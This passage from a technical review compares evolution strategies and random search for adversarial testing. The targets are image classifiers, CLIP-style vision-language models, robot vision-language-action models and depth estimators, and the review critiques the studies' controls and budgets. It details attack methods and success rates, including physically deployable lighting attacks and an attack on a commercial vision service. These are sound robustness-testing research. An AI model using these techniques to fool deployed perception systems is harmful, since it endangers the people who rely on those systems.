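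If the simulator takes its random numbers from a seed, a remedy that takes less computation is to use the same seed for every candidate in a generation. Some of the noise then affects all candidates equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. But if the whole search uses one seed, it may find a lamp setting that causes a failure only with that seed.

Even when the ranking works well, the best score in a noisy search is usually higher than that candidate's true average. Suppose all 1,000 grasps have the same true average slip of 6 mm, with the same noise as before. The largest measured slip will be about 12.5 mm on average, and the extra 6.5 mm comes entirely from noise.

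The tester should therefore rerun the best configuration on fresh seeds and report only the average of the new runs. Twenty reruns would estimate the average slip to within about 0.9 mm, with 95% confidence. If the tester retests ten configurations and picks the worst, that result is also inflated, though by less, and the chosen configuration needs another set of runs.

The same applies to dropped cups. If the arm drops the cup in 2% of grasps whatever the lighting, 1,000 grasps will produce about twenty drops, and each will look like a lighting failure. Repeating each of those twenty lighting settings three times takes 60 grasps. A setting that causes a drop half the time has an 88% chance of failing at least once in the three repeats, compared with 6% for a setting with the ordinary 2% rate. The tester can then spend longer on the few settings that fail again.

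### What an unsuccessful search shows

A local optimum does little harm to a tester who needs only one failure. It matters more when a tester compares two arms, because the search might get stuck at a low local maximum for the first arm and find the global maximum for the second. The first arm would then look more robust when it may be less so. Using the same number of restarts for both arms reduces this risk but does not remove it. Local optima do the most harm when the tester claims to have found the worst case, or concludes from an unsuccessful search that there are no failures.

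Random draws support a limited version of that last conclusion. If 500 random draws are all safe, the failure rate p is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, because (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ falls to 5% when p is about 0.006. The same calculation gives a bound of about 1% for 300 safe draws.

That rate applies only to the distribution that produced the draws. Suppose the tester drew lamp positions evenly along the rail, and the arm fails only when the lamp is in a stretch that makes up 0.5% of it. If the lamp in a real factory is in that stretch half the time, the arm will fail half the time. The bound also allows for a small region where the arm drops the cup on every attempt, so it gives little information about the worst case.

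Five hundred safe grasps from CMA-ES do not give even this bound on the failure rate, because each generation's draws depend on earlier results. Suppose the arm drops the cup at 5% of settings, all at the far right of the rail, while slip increases gently towards the left. The search follows the increasing slip to the left and may spend all 500 grasps there without a drop. The chance that 500 uniform random draws would all miss the failures is less than 1 in 100 billion. Reweighting the CMA-ES samples to match a uniform distribution would not help, because a sample with no failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero under any weights.

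To rule out failures, the tester needs to know something about the untested settings. If moving the lamp by 1 cm could never change the slip by more than 1 mm, then testing every 2 cm along the rail would show the largest possible slip to within 1 mm. Without noise, this takes 61 grasps. With six parameters and the same number of steps for each, it would take about 50 billion. The slip also has no such limit when a gripper holds a cup, since moving the lamp slightly can turn a firm grasp into a drop.

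## Results on pixel perturbations

Most direct comparisons of evolution strategies come from attacks that make small changes to an image's pixels. These attacks have thousands of parameters, while the lamp search has two. The main experiments attack networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Unless another limit is given, no pixel value may change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is much harder. The networks mostly date from 2014 and 2015 and the attacks from 2018 to 2021, so the results are useful for comparing search methods but are weak evidence of how robust current models are.

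### NES and one pixel at a time

The NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues estimates each gradient from a population of 50 random perturbations instead of changing one pixel value at a time. In targeted attacks on 1,000 images against the network Inception v3, with a limit of one million queries per image, it succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries. The pixel-by-pixel method needs 536,406 queries to move every pixel value up and down once, so 11,550 queries would cover only about 2% of its first gradient estimate.

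Earlier attacks didn't measure the whole gradient before updating the image. ZOO, from 2017, updated a few coordinates at a time. Ilyas and colleagues say that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than such methods, but they made no direct comparison because ZOO measures perturbation size differently and runs for a fixed budget. NES very probably saves queries, but how many is uncertain.

The attack still succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries, when the network returned only its top label and that label's score. Ilyas and colleagues used this version on Google Cloud Vision and, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, made the service label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

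### One parent or CMA-ES

Meunier and colleagues compared several search methods on Inception v3, using square tiles to reduce the number of values to search. The table gives their results for the 50-tile setting. Untargeted attacks used 10,000 images with up to 10,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks used 1,000 images with up to 100,000 queries per image. Query counts cover only successful attacks.

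| Search | Untargeted success | Mean queries | Median | Targeted success | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure random search | 38.2% | 527 | 5 | – | – | – |
| (1+1), Gaussian steps | 92.8% | 661 | 66 | – | – | – |
| (1+1), Cauchy steps | 97.3% | 510 | 63 | 83.2% | 9,789 | 6,049 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal | 98.7% | 623 | 191 | 94.0% | 6,768 | 3,797 |
| CMA-ES, full matrix | 99.2% | 630 | 259 | 100% | 6,662 | 4,692 |

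The (1+1) strategy was quick on easy images but failed on more of the hard ones than CMA-ES, which was slower on a typical untargeted attack but more reliable on targeted ones. Part of the gap in untargeted success rates came from the objective. When Meunier and colleagues replaced the usual training loss with the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label, the success rate rose to 98.8% for the (1+1) strategy with Cauchy steps and 99.4% for full CMA-ES, narrowing the gap from 1.9 percentage points to 0.6.

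Learnt correlations again explain little of CMA-ES's success. Fifty tiles can't form a square grid, so the setting presumably means 50 tiles along each side, or 7,500 values across three colour channels. With that many values and the default learning rates, the sampling distribution of the "full" version would have stayed almost spherical.

The same pattern appeared on a CIFAR-10 network that Meunier and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. With a perturbation limit of 0.031 and 20,000 queries, full CMA-ES succeeded on 40.2% of images, the diagonal version on 34.7% and the (1+1) strategy on 31.7%. Projected gradient descent, which had access to the network's weights, succeeded on 36%, but it ran for only 20 steps. A non-evolutionary local search over the corners of the allowed region did best, at 42%.

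### Is the population responsible?

In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) tested whether a population is better than a single candidate. They searched over a 32 by 32 colour grid, or 3,072 values, and enlarged the result to the image's size. CMA-ES used a population of 25, while the (1+1) strategy and NES tried one candidate at a time. Each search could use up to 10,000 queries. The table gives the success rate and the median number of queries, with failures counted as 10,000.

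| Attack | (1+1) | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.2%, 3 | 94.9%, 3 | 100%, 3 |
| Inception v3 | 69.5%, 32 | 86.9%, 71 | 98.9%, 53 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.7%, 17 | 89.8%, 19 | 99.9%, 21 |
| ResNet-50, limit 0.01 | 22.1%, 10,000 | 35.7%, 10,000 | 83.5%, 1,276 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 6.2%, 10,000 | 4.2%, 10,000 | 77.1%, 4,876 |

CMA-ES had the highest success rate in every row. But at the usual limit of 0.05, many of the untargeted attacks barely tested the search. On ResNet-50, CMA-ES fooled the network on half the images within 21 queries, before it had completed its first generation of 25 and updated its distribution. Random noise on a coarse grid was enough for those images. CMA-ES had its largest leads in the last two rows, which are better tests of the search.

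Qiu and colleagues suggest that the population may explain these leads, but say this needs further investigation. CMA-ES also averages its best candidates and controls its step size differently, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the population. NES was also at an unusual disadvantage because it estimated the gradient from one random direction, which gives a very noisy estimate.

The tiling study gives another reason for caution. With 30 tiles a side, a similar number of values and the same limit and query budget, Meunier and colleagues' (1+1) strategy fooled Inception v3 on 87.6% of images with Gaussian steps and 95.2% with Cauchy steps, compared with 69.5% for Qiu and colleagues' version. CMA-ES reached 98.9% in both studies. The single-parent result therefore depends heavily on the search setup. One possible cause of the difference is that Qiu and colleagues clipped values to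 the limit instead of using a tanh mapping. They drew the starting values with a standard deviation of 1, so about 96% lay beyond the limit of 0.05, where a small change has no effect on the image.

These results are good evidence that CMA-ES is more dependable than a simple (1+1) strategy on hard images. Testing whether the population is the reason would require an experiment that varies only the population size.

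### One pattern for all images

Willmott and colleagues looked for *universal* perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on most images. In their CMA-ES attack, each candidate was a 3 by 3 colour tile repeated across the image, so the search had only 27 parameters. The attack scored each candidate on a fresh batch of images, querying each image once. Their other attack estimated a gradient for an 8 by 8 tile, which has 192 parameters, by querying each image twice, once with a small change added and once with it subtracted.

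Both attacks used 40,000 images for the search, and Willmott and colleagues tested the resulting patterns on 10,000 others. A fixed number of images replaces the median query count here.

| Network | CMA-ES, 40,000 queries | Gradient estimates, 80,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| VGG-16 | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

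CMA-ES won on only one of the five networks, but it had half as many queries. In a test on handwritten digits, where both methods had 1,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.3, CMA-ES fooled the network on 49.9% of digits and the gradient estimates fooled it on 88.7%.

The likely reason is that the gradient method compares two patterns on the same image, so the image's difficulty cancels out. CMA-ES ranks candidates tried on different images, so a poor pattern can rank above a better one because its images were easier. This is the same problem as ranking lamp settings under different simulator seeds. CMA-ES could avoid it by testing all candidates on the same images, but that would break the rule of one query per image.

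Targeted patterns needed far more queries. CMA-ES took 40 million queries with 1,200 parameters to make ResNet-50 classify 20.6% of images as ocarinas. The gradient estimates reached 44.5% with 4 million queries and 3,072 parameters. Willmott and colleagues tried only one target label with CMA-ES because the search took so long.

### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the main challenge to CMA-ES on pixels, adapts almost nothing during its search. It starts from one current image and repeatedly changes a square at a random position, setting each colour channel within the square to the upper or lower limit of its allowed range. It keeps the change if the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring other label shrinks, and otherwise discards it.

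They call this random search, but each trial starts from the best image so far, unlike in the pure random search described earlier. It resembles a (1+1) evolution strategy whose step sizes follow a fixed schedule. On a 224 by 224 image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels a side to 3 over 10,000 queries. The starting image has thin vertical stripes of random colours added, because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them.

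In untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per network, with up to 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. Its successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, with medians of 24, 11 and 1. For CMA-ES with a full covariance matrix, the averages were 630, 270 and 219, and the medians were 259, 143 and 107.

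Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the CMA-ES figures from Meunier and colleagues instead of rerunning the attack, so CMA-ES and Square Attack were tested on different samples of images and with different objectives. With a margin objective similar to Square Attack's, the number of queries CMA-ES needs on Inception v3 falls from 630 to 491, which is still two and a half times as many as Square Attack needs.

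Square Attack is also useful to testers who have the network's weights, because some defences give a network misleading gradients without making it robust. One such network for handwritten digits still classified 59.8% of images correctly under projected gradient descent with 100 restarts, but only 16.7% under one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries. Both attacks had a limit on the total squared change to the image. Square Attack became part of AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests, and *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) still used it as a black-box baseline.

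### Adaptation or shape

Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured how much the squares contribute by keeping the rule for accepting changes and varying the changes the attack proposed. Every version fooled ResNet-50 on all the images, so the versions differed only in the number of queries they used.

| Pixels changed at each step | Direction of change | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median |
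|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Separate for each pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same within each colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Separate for each pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same within each colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The shape and uniform colour of the changes reduced the mean number of queries from 401 to 73. With scattered pixels, the attack would have needed more queries on average than CMA-ES, which took 270. The attack's advantage therefore comes mostly from the kind of change it proposes, rather than from accepting or rejecting one change at a time.

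CMA-ES benefited from a similar choice in the tiling study. With 30 tiles, Meunier and colleagues restricted the diagonal version to the upper or lower limit in each tile, and its median on Inception v3 fell from 189 queries to 20 with little change in success rate. That median is slightly lower than Square Attack's 24, but the mean of 424 was much higher than Square Attack's, so Square Attack did better on the harder images.

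A search could combine both ideas by keeping the squares and learning which sizes, positions and colours work best. Learning the size alone probably wouldn't help much. On ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the initial area of the square from 1.25% to 40% of the image, and the mean number of queries stayed below 140. Learning positions may help more, since the object usually fills only part of the photograph. A learned distribution would have to save at least as many queries as it took to learn, which is difficult when the median attack takes eleven. Training it beforehand on other networks would avoid those queries, but the comparison would then have to count the extra access and computation.

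Hand-designed changes can also miss patterns that a network is sensitive to. Andriushchenko and colleagues use a pattern of alternating signs to show why their convergence proof doesn't cover the final attack. If a network were sensitive only to a fine checkerboard, brightening a 2 by 2 square would leave the objective unchanged to a first approximation, because the effects of two pixels would cancel those of the other two. Their argument for using squares also relies on the small square filters of convolutional networks, so it may not hold for other architectures.

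### Populations and gradients on vision-language models

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) uses a population of candidates to attack models that handle several perception tasks. Its method, CoEvoAttack, alters the pixels of one object so that a model misidentifies it, for example labelling a cat as a dog. The attack is white-box because every candidate also follows the model's gradient. The results can therefore help show whether a population improves gradient search, but they don't apply to black-box search.

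CoEvoAttack keeps nine candidate perturbations and nine text representations close to the original object's category. After each gradient step, it retains the best third of the perturbations and refills the population with mutated copies and mixtures of them. It selects the text representations separately and uses them to push the image away from its original meaning. The perturbation limit is 32/255, or about 0.125, and the search runs for 100 steps.

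Lin and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 images and four tasks: captioning, object detection, naming the object in a region, and locating a named object. The altered images misled Florence-2 on all four tasks in 44.3% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the strongest earlier attack in their main comparison. The same images misled two other models on all four tasks in 51.0% and 22.4% of cases, compared with 40.5% and 20.4%.

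They also claim a theoretical advantage over following a single path, but they prove only that several independent random starts are more likely than one to include a start in a successful region. This is the usual argument for restarts, and it would apply equally to nine separate gradient searches. A further result is that the best score so far never falls, which is true of any search that saves its best candidate. Neither result proves that selection, mutation or mixing helps.

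The evidence for those steps is therefore experimental, and it is mixed. Starting from a gradient attack restricted to the object, the population of perturbations raised success on all four tasks from 31.1% to 41.4%. The text population alone raised it to 44.0%, and adding the population of perturbations then raised it only to 44.3%. The same addition had a larger effect on the rate of misleading at least three tasks, which rose from 58.8% to 62.3%. But nine candidates require about nine times as many gradient calculations as one, and the experiments don't include a comparison with nine independent gradient searches.

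Success on all four tasks stayed between 43.2% and 44.3% as the number of perturbations varied from 6 to 15, and was highest at nine. If the benefit came mainly from having more starts, success should have kept rising with the number of perturbations.

The supplement also overstates CoEvoAttack's advantage over attacks that follow one gradient path. It reports 62.3% on all four tasks, but the main results give that figure for at least three tasks and 44.3% for all four. A single-path attack optimised only for naming the object reached 42.0%, so the measured advantage is about two percentage points, not twenty.

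### What thousands of dimensions do to a population

A population of 25 explores a large share of the possible directions when there are ten attack parameters, but when there are 3,072, 25 random directions capture on average about 0.8% of the gradient's squared length. A single-parent search that makes 25 trials in turn samples just as many directions and can move after each success. On a smooth slope, the population therefore provides little extra information per query. Its remaining advantages are parallel evaluation and less noisy moves.

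A few dozen images also cannot show where the separate hills lie in a space with thousands of dimensions, and even the shape of a single hill takes too long to learn. Knowing that neighbouring pixels should change together therefore helps more than adapting the distribution. A tester with ten scene parameters, however, can use CMA-ES to learn the shape of a hill within an ordinary query budget, and seldom has a known structure, like the square of neighbouring pixels, to build in beforehand.

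## Results on scenes, lighting and robots

Evolution strategies should work best when the attack has few parameters and each has a physical meaning. The robot tests in Eva-VLA have between two and four parameters. Liu and colleagues searched separately over the rotation of an object on the table, the settings of a light, and the position of a picture lying on the table. They tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The models include OpenVLA, its later version OpenVLA-OFT, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

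The tests run in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites contain shorter tasks, and the Long suite contains tasks with several steps. Running out of time counts as a failure.

The rotation test has three parameters, yaw, pitch and roll, and the object may take any orientation. The picture has two, its coordinates on the table. It is an ordinary image such as a barcode or QR code, and the search changes only where it lies. The light has four parameters, and its brightness at a point z is

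L(z) = I · exp(−‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2r²)

where (x, y) is the centre, I is the brightness there and r is the radius. At a distance r from the centre the light has 61% of its full brightness, and at 2r it has 14%. The formula only describes a bright spot. It has no term for shadows, so a search over these four numbers is poorly suited to finding a failure like the shadowed cup handle.

For each candidate, the objective compares the model's actions with those it takes in the unaltered scene:

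f = −Σ cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ) + B · d

Here aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the actions at step i without and with the change, d is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise, and B is a constant. The sum grows as the actions differ more from the usual ones. An arm can take a different route and still succeed, so B is large enough to outweigh the sum.

The graded part of the score may be a poor guide. Each action consists of six numbers for the arm's movement and one for the gripper. If the gripper command is 1 and the arm moves 0.1 to the left instead of 0.1 to the right, the cosine falls only from 1 to 0.98. If the arm moves correctly but the gripper opens instead of closing, making the command −1, the cosine falls to about −0.98. With numbers like these, the score mostly measures the timing of the gripper and barely changes when the arm moves the wrong way.

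CMA-ES tried 10 candidates per iteration for up to 50 iterations, or at most 500 evaluations. With two to four parameters, that is enough to renew the covariance matrix several times. The table gives average failure rates over the four suites. "Random" means Liu and colleagues drew the parameters uniformly from their ranges, without search.

| Model | Change | Unaltered scene | Random | Optimised |
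|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Rotation | 24% | 56% | 83% |
| OpenVLA | Light | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| OpenVLA | Picture | 24% | 33% | 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Rotation | 5% | 42% | 68% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Light | 5% | 26% | 48% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Picture | 5% | 21% | 57% |
| π0.5 | Rotation | 4% | 35% | 86% |

Random rotation alone raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 32 percentage points, and optimisation added another 27. Optimisation mattered more for the picture, where random placement added about 10 points and optimisation another 38. OpenVLA did worst on long tasks, failing 46% of them in the unaltered scene, 77% with random rotations and 98% with optimised ones.

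The two tests also rank the models differently. Under random rotations, π0.5 fails much less often than OpenVLA (35% against 56%), but after optimisation it fails slightly more often (86% against 83%). π0.5 is therefore the better choice if objects are expected to lie at random angles, but there is little reason to prefer either model if the worst angle is what matters.

When the object was rotated, the arm usually began along its normal path but put the object down in the wrong place. When the lighting was changed, the arm often failed to complete the grasp or stopped early. A picture on the table made the arm oscillate and lose contact with the object.

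### What 500 random draws would find

The random column gives the failure rate of a typical configuration, while the optimised column gives the failure rate after up to 500 evaluations. A fair control would be a random search that also gets 500 evaluations and reports its worst draw, but the results don't include one. If only 1% of configurations caused failure, 500 random draws would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.993. Failures were far more common here. Random rotations made π0.5 fail 35% of the time, so a tester drawing rotations at random would see a failure after about three runs on average.

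A single failed run doesn't prove that the rotation caused it, so the control needs retests. Let p be the failure rate of one particular rotation over many runs. Suppose a tester draws rotations at random, runs each once and keeps the first that fails. The chance of keeping a rotation is proportional to its p, so in new runs the kept rotation fails at an expected rate of

E[p²] / E[p]

If every rotation caused failure in 35% of runs, the first rotation to fail would also fail in 35% of new runs, and keeping it would gain nothing. But suppose 30% of rotations always cause failure and each of the others causes it in 7% of runs. The average is still 35%, but the first rotation to fail would, on average, fail again in 87% of new runs. That is close to the 86% that CMA-ES reached with a budget of 500 evaluations.

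These proportions are invented, but they fit the published random result. The published averages therefore can't show whether CMA-ES beat a tester who kept the first failure. A more careful random search would also fit in the budget. The tester could run 100 random rotations once each, then give the roughly 35 that caused failure ten more runs each, for about 450 runs in total. Any rotation that always caused failure would stand out in the repeated runs.

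With five hundred evaluations, the tester could try the picture at every position on a 22 by 22 grid and map where on the table the picture does harm. CMA-ES would give only the path to one bad position.

The optimised figures need fresh runs too, because chance failures inflate the results of any noisy search. Noise can also mislead the search. OpenVLA fails 46% of Long tasks with nothing changed, so if each candidate gets a single run, four or five out of ten would fail even if rotation had no effect. The failure bonus would put all of these in the better half of the ranking, nearly filling it.

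Failure rates rose steeply over the first 20 iterations and levelled off at around iteration 40. This suggests that a longer search of the same kind would add little. Random draws produce a similar curve, so the results do not show that an adaptive search was necessary. If 5% of configurations cause failure, the chance of having found one is 64% after 20 random draws and 92% after 50, after which it levels off.

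Liu and colleagues also changed the scale of the variations, which lowered the failure rate from 98% to 18%. The failures evidently depend on the particular settings that the search found. As in AdvDreamer's similar test, the steep drop is not evidence that these are the worst settings, because we would expect one around any local optimum.

Adversarial training with the generated failures cut the failure rate substantially, from 85.8% to 56.8%, but the retrained model still failed more than half the time. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from CMA-ES, because extra variety in training can help by itself. In the viewpoint experiments of Ruan and colleagues, random viewpoints alone produced about half of ResNet-50's gain. The drop in failure rate is also more meaningful if it was measured by running a new search against the retrained model, since the model may have learnt to handle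 the old failures but still fail in other cases.

Evidence from real robots is more limited. The revised version of the study presents its real-arm results only qualitatively, but an earlier version reports trials with OpenVLA on a small arm watched by a fixed camera. The arm grasped, positioned and placed objects in 150 trials, 50 for each kind of change. Attacks succeeded in 44.6% of trials on average, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. A more serious problem is that OpenVLA fails nearly a quarter of simulated tasks without any attack, so the 44.6% needs to be compared with the same arm's failure rate in an unaltered scene.

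### Tasks that nobody could do

Allowing every orientation widens the rotation test but makes it less clear what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues give a knocked-over cup as an example of a chaotic but possible scene, and a kitchen robot should cope with that. But in half of all orientations, the opening of a cup or bowl points below the horizontal. If the instruction is to put something into the bowl, a person would have to turn the bowl over first, and a robot with one simple gripper may not be able to.

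A cup balanced on its rim at 40° won't stay there once the simulation starts. If it falls over, it ends up in a pose that the three angles don't describe. Many different angles may lead to the same final pose, in which case the objective has flat areas with sharp edges between them. If the simulator instead holds the cup at 40°, the scene could not occur on a real table.

π0.5 completed 65% of its tasks under random rotations, which is more than one would expect if every upside-down object made its task impossible. Many of the tasks must therefore have remained possible, perhaps because the object settled into an easier pose or its orientation did not matter. This is less reassuring about the optimised rotations. A search that gets a large bonus for failure will favour impossible tasks if there are any, because they fail every time.

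A tester can check whether a scene is solvable by giving it to a person who steers the simulated arm, or to a planning program that knows every object's exact position. Only failures in scenes that the person or program can solve should count against the model. The tester needs to check only the final configuration for each task, not all 500 candidates. For the rotation test, a simpler remedy is to let the object's yaw vary freely and choose its pose from a short list of stable ones, such as upright, on its side and upside down. The search then covers one angle for each pose.

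### Small changes of camera and light

Feasibility is less of a concern when the change is small. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used a method they call CMA-Search to look for errors close to images that a classifier got right. They trained classifiers on about half a million rendered images of objects in 11 categories and drew the camera and light settings uniformly from fixed ranges. Because they had set the ranges, they could require every candidate to stay within the training distribution.

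The camera has ten parameters: three for its position, three for the point it looks at, three for its upward direction and one for its field of view. Each scene has one to four lights, and each light has eleven parameters for its position, aim, colour and size. CMA-Search starts from the settings of a correctly classified image and moves its Gaussian towards settings that lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It stops at the first misclassification or after 15 generations.

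The table shows each classifier's accuracy on new images of the training objects and the share of correctly classified images for which CMA-Search found an error nearby.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
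| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For ResNet-18, the camera moved by only 1.83% of its range on average before the error appeared, and the light settings changed by 6.52%. In Madan and colleagues' examples, the two images look almost the same to a person.

ResNet-18 misclassifies a quarter of new images, so errors within the training distribution are common. The new finding is how close these errors lie to correctly classified images. The camera search almost always succeeds more often on less accurate classifiers, so its success rate partly measures ordinary accuracy. Comparing two classifiers by success rate alone would therefore be misleading.

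This experiment also lacks a comparison with random sampling at an equal budget. With the default population of ten for ten parameters, 15 generations use 150 evaluations. If 0.8% of the settings near a typical image caused an error, 150 random draws from that neighbourhood would find one 70% of the time, almost matching CMA-Search's 71% for ResNet-18. Covariance adaptation can't have contributed much either. Renewing most of the matrix takes about 280 evaluations with ten parameters, so for most of the run CMA-Search samples from a nearly round distribution with a moving centre.

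Madan and colleagues also plotted the settings of all the misclassified images and found the errors spread over camera positions, directions and fields of view, with no clear pattern. This suits a local search, which can find an error from almost any starting point. It would also be wrong to report a single bad region of camera positions for these classifiers, even if the search found many errors there.

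They chose CMA-ES because gradient descent through their differentiable renderer struggled to find errors with so few parameters. They give no success rates for gradient descent, so the size of the difference is unknown. Some difference is plausible, because if a classifier's score depends about equally on n inputs, small changes to all of them have a combined effect proportional to n. An attack on ten camera settings therefore gains much less from small changes than an attack on thousands of pixels. This explains why small gradient steps achieve less with few parameters, but not why ranked samples should achieve more. In the traffic-sign experiments of Venkatesh and colleagues, gradient steps from random starts beat CMA-ES with both seven and seventeen parameters.

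Madan and colleagues used a simpler experiment to study the effect of the number of parameters without the difficulties of rendering. They trained small networks to distinguish points from two boxes, one with coordinates between −10 and 10 and the other between 20 and 40. In earlier work on this kind of problem, projected gradient descent worked only with more than 60 dimensions. With 20 dimensions, CMA-Search found errors near almost every correctly classified point, even though the networks were more than 99% accurate on random test points. It had up to 1,500 generations, a hundred times as many as for the rendered images.

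In this experiment, retraining with 20,000 errors found by CMA-Search added to 100,000 ordinary training points didn't help: with 100 dimensions, the search still succeeded 100% of the time. By contrast, Eva-VLA's training data reduced failures by 29 percentage points, possibly because an object's rotation has three dimensions, which a modest number of examples can cover, while 20,000 points are extremely sparse in 100 dimensions.

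### Relighting photographs

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language models by changing the lighting in photographs. Their Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA) used three lights, each with four parameters that set its position, brightness and radius, as in Eva-VLA. IC-Light, a generative model that relights photographs, produced the altered images. ITA used CMA-ES to search for lights that lowered the model's probability for the correct label, with 20 candidates per iteration for 200 iterations, or 4,000 evaluations. The test images were 300 photographs of everyday objects, and each model had to choose among 80 labels.

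*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) used the same photographs to test a different light, a single coloured triangle. Nine parameters set its position, size, colour and corners, and a genetic algorithm searched over them with a population of 50 for up to 200 generations. The table gives accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

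| Lighting | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Earlier attack with natural light | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Earlier attack with shadows | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| ITA, random lights | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| ITA, optimised lights | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Coloured triangle, optimised | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

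ITA's random lights did more damage to all four models than either earlier attack, so the way a tester describes the lighting can matter more than the search that follows. Some of the damage may come from IC-Light, which redraws the photograph as well as relighting it. Relighting each photograph to match its original lighting would show how much of the damage comes from the redrawing. GPT-4o rated the originals 3.65 for naturalness on a four-point scale, the randomly lit images between 2.2 and 2.6, and the optimised ones between 2.1 and 2.2.

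Optimisation lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 25 percentage points. The random row again shows one draw per photograph, while each optimised result follows up to 4,000 evaluations. One random draw made OpenCLIP wrong on 29% of photographs. If every photograph were equally vulnerable, three draws would produce at least one error on 64% of them, more than the 54% that ITA reached. Three draws would not be enough in practice, because photographs surely differ and some may resist any lighting, but a random search with the same budget could make 4,000.

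In ITA's favour, its published procedure ends by drawing a new set of lights from the final distribution, so the result isn't merely the luckiest of 4,000 evaluations. But the search may have found more adversarial lighting along the way than the set it returns.

In an ablation, ITA succeeded most often with two lights, although the main experiments used three. A third light adds four parameters, which makes the search harder. It may also weaken the best possible attack, because brightness has a lower limit of 0.5 and the search therefore cannot switch the light off.

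The coloured triangle's apparent win over CMA-ES can't support Zhao and colleagues' claim that genetic algorithms explore better where other methods get trapped. The triangle attack had up to 10,000 evaluations per photograph, against ITA's 4,000, and stopped at the first error. It also pasted a half-transparent patch of colour over the picture, hiding part of the image, while ITA changed the lighting of the whole scene. Comparing the two optimisers would require running both on the same triangle with the same number of evaluations.

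In another of their tests, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell to 44% when the genetic algorithm minimised the probability of the correct label, and to 31% when it minimised the logarithm of that probability. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the logarithm's greater sensitivity at small values. But their algorithm picks parents by tournament, in which the better candidate wins by any margin, and taking the logarithm doesn't change which candidate is better. The 13-point difference must have some other cause, such as chance or another difference between the runs. Differences of this size between optimisers are equally suspect unless the experimenters repeat the runs.

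One practical advantage of the triangle is that a tester can make it with a torch, a sheet of coloured plastic and a paper cutout. Zhao and colleagues filmed objects lit this way, and the models also misidentified objects in the videos, though some did so much less consistently than others.

### A projector in the loop

The search can also control a real device instead of a simulator. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) attacked models that estimate the distance of every point in a scene from a single image. For each candidate, a projector shone a pattern of coloured light onto an object in a scale model of a room, a camera took a picture, and the depth model processed it. The search minimised the difference between the estimated depths and those of the same scene without the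 object, with the aim of making the object vanish from the depth estimates.

The search can't use gradients, because nobody can differentiate through a real wall and a real lens. It sets the red, green and blue values of each point in the pattern. The population sizes of 28 to 32 follow Hansen's default formula, which implies about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters. Kusakabe and colleagues therefore used sep-CMA-ES, which stores only a variance for each parameter.

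Kusakabe and colleagues compared sep-CMA-ES with MOEA/D, an evolutionary algorithm from an earlier projector study. Each method ran for 900 generations of 28 candidates, or 25,200 projections, and sep-CMA-ES made more of the object disappear. The other lighting and robot studies lack such an equal-budget comparison, but the two methods here searched different spaces. MOEA/D combined a few local patterns, while sep-CMA-ES could set every point freely, and Kusakabe and colleagues attribute the result to this freedom. Adapting the variances probably contributed less, because at default rates and with a population of 28, renewing most of them takes roughly 670 to 930 generations, which is most or all of the search.

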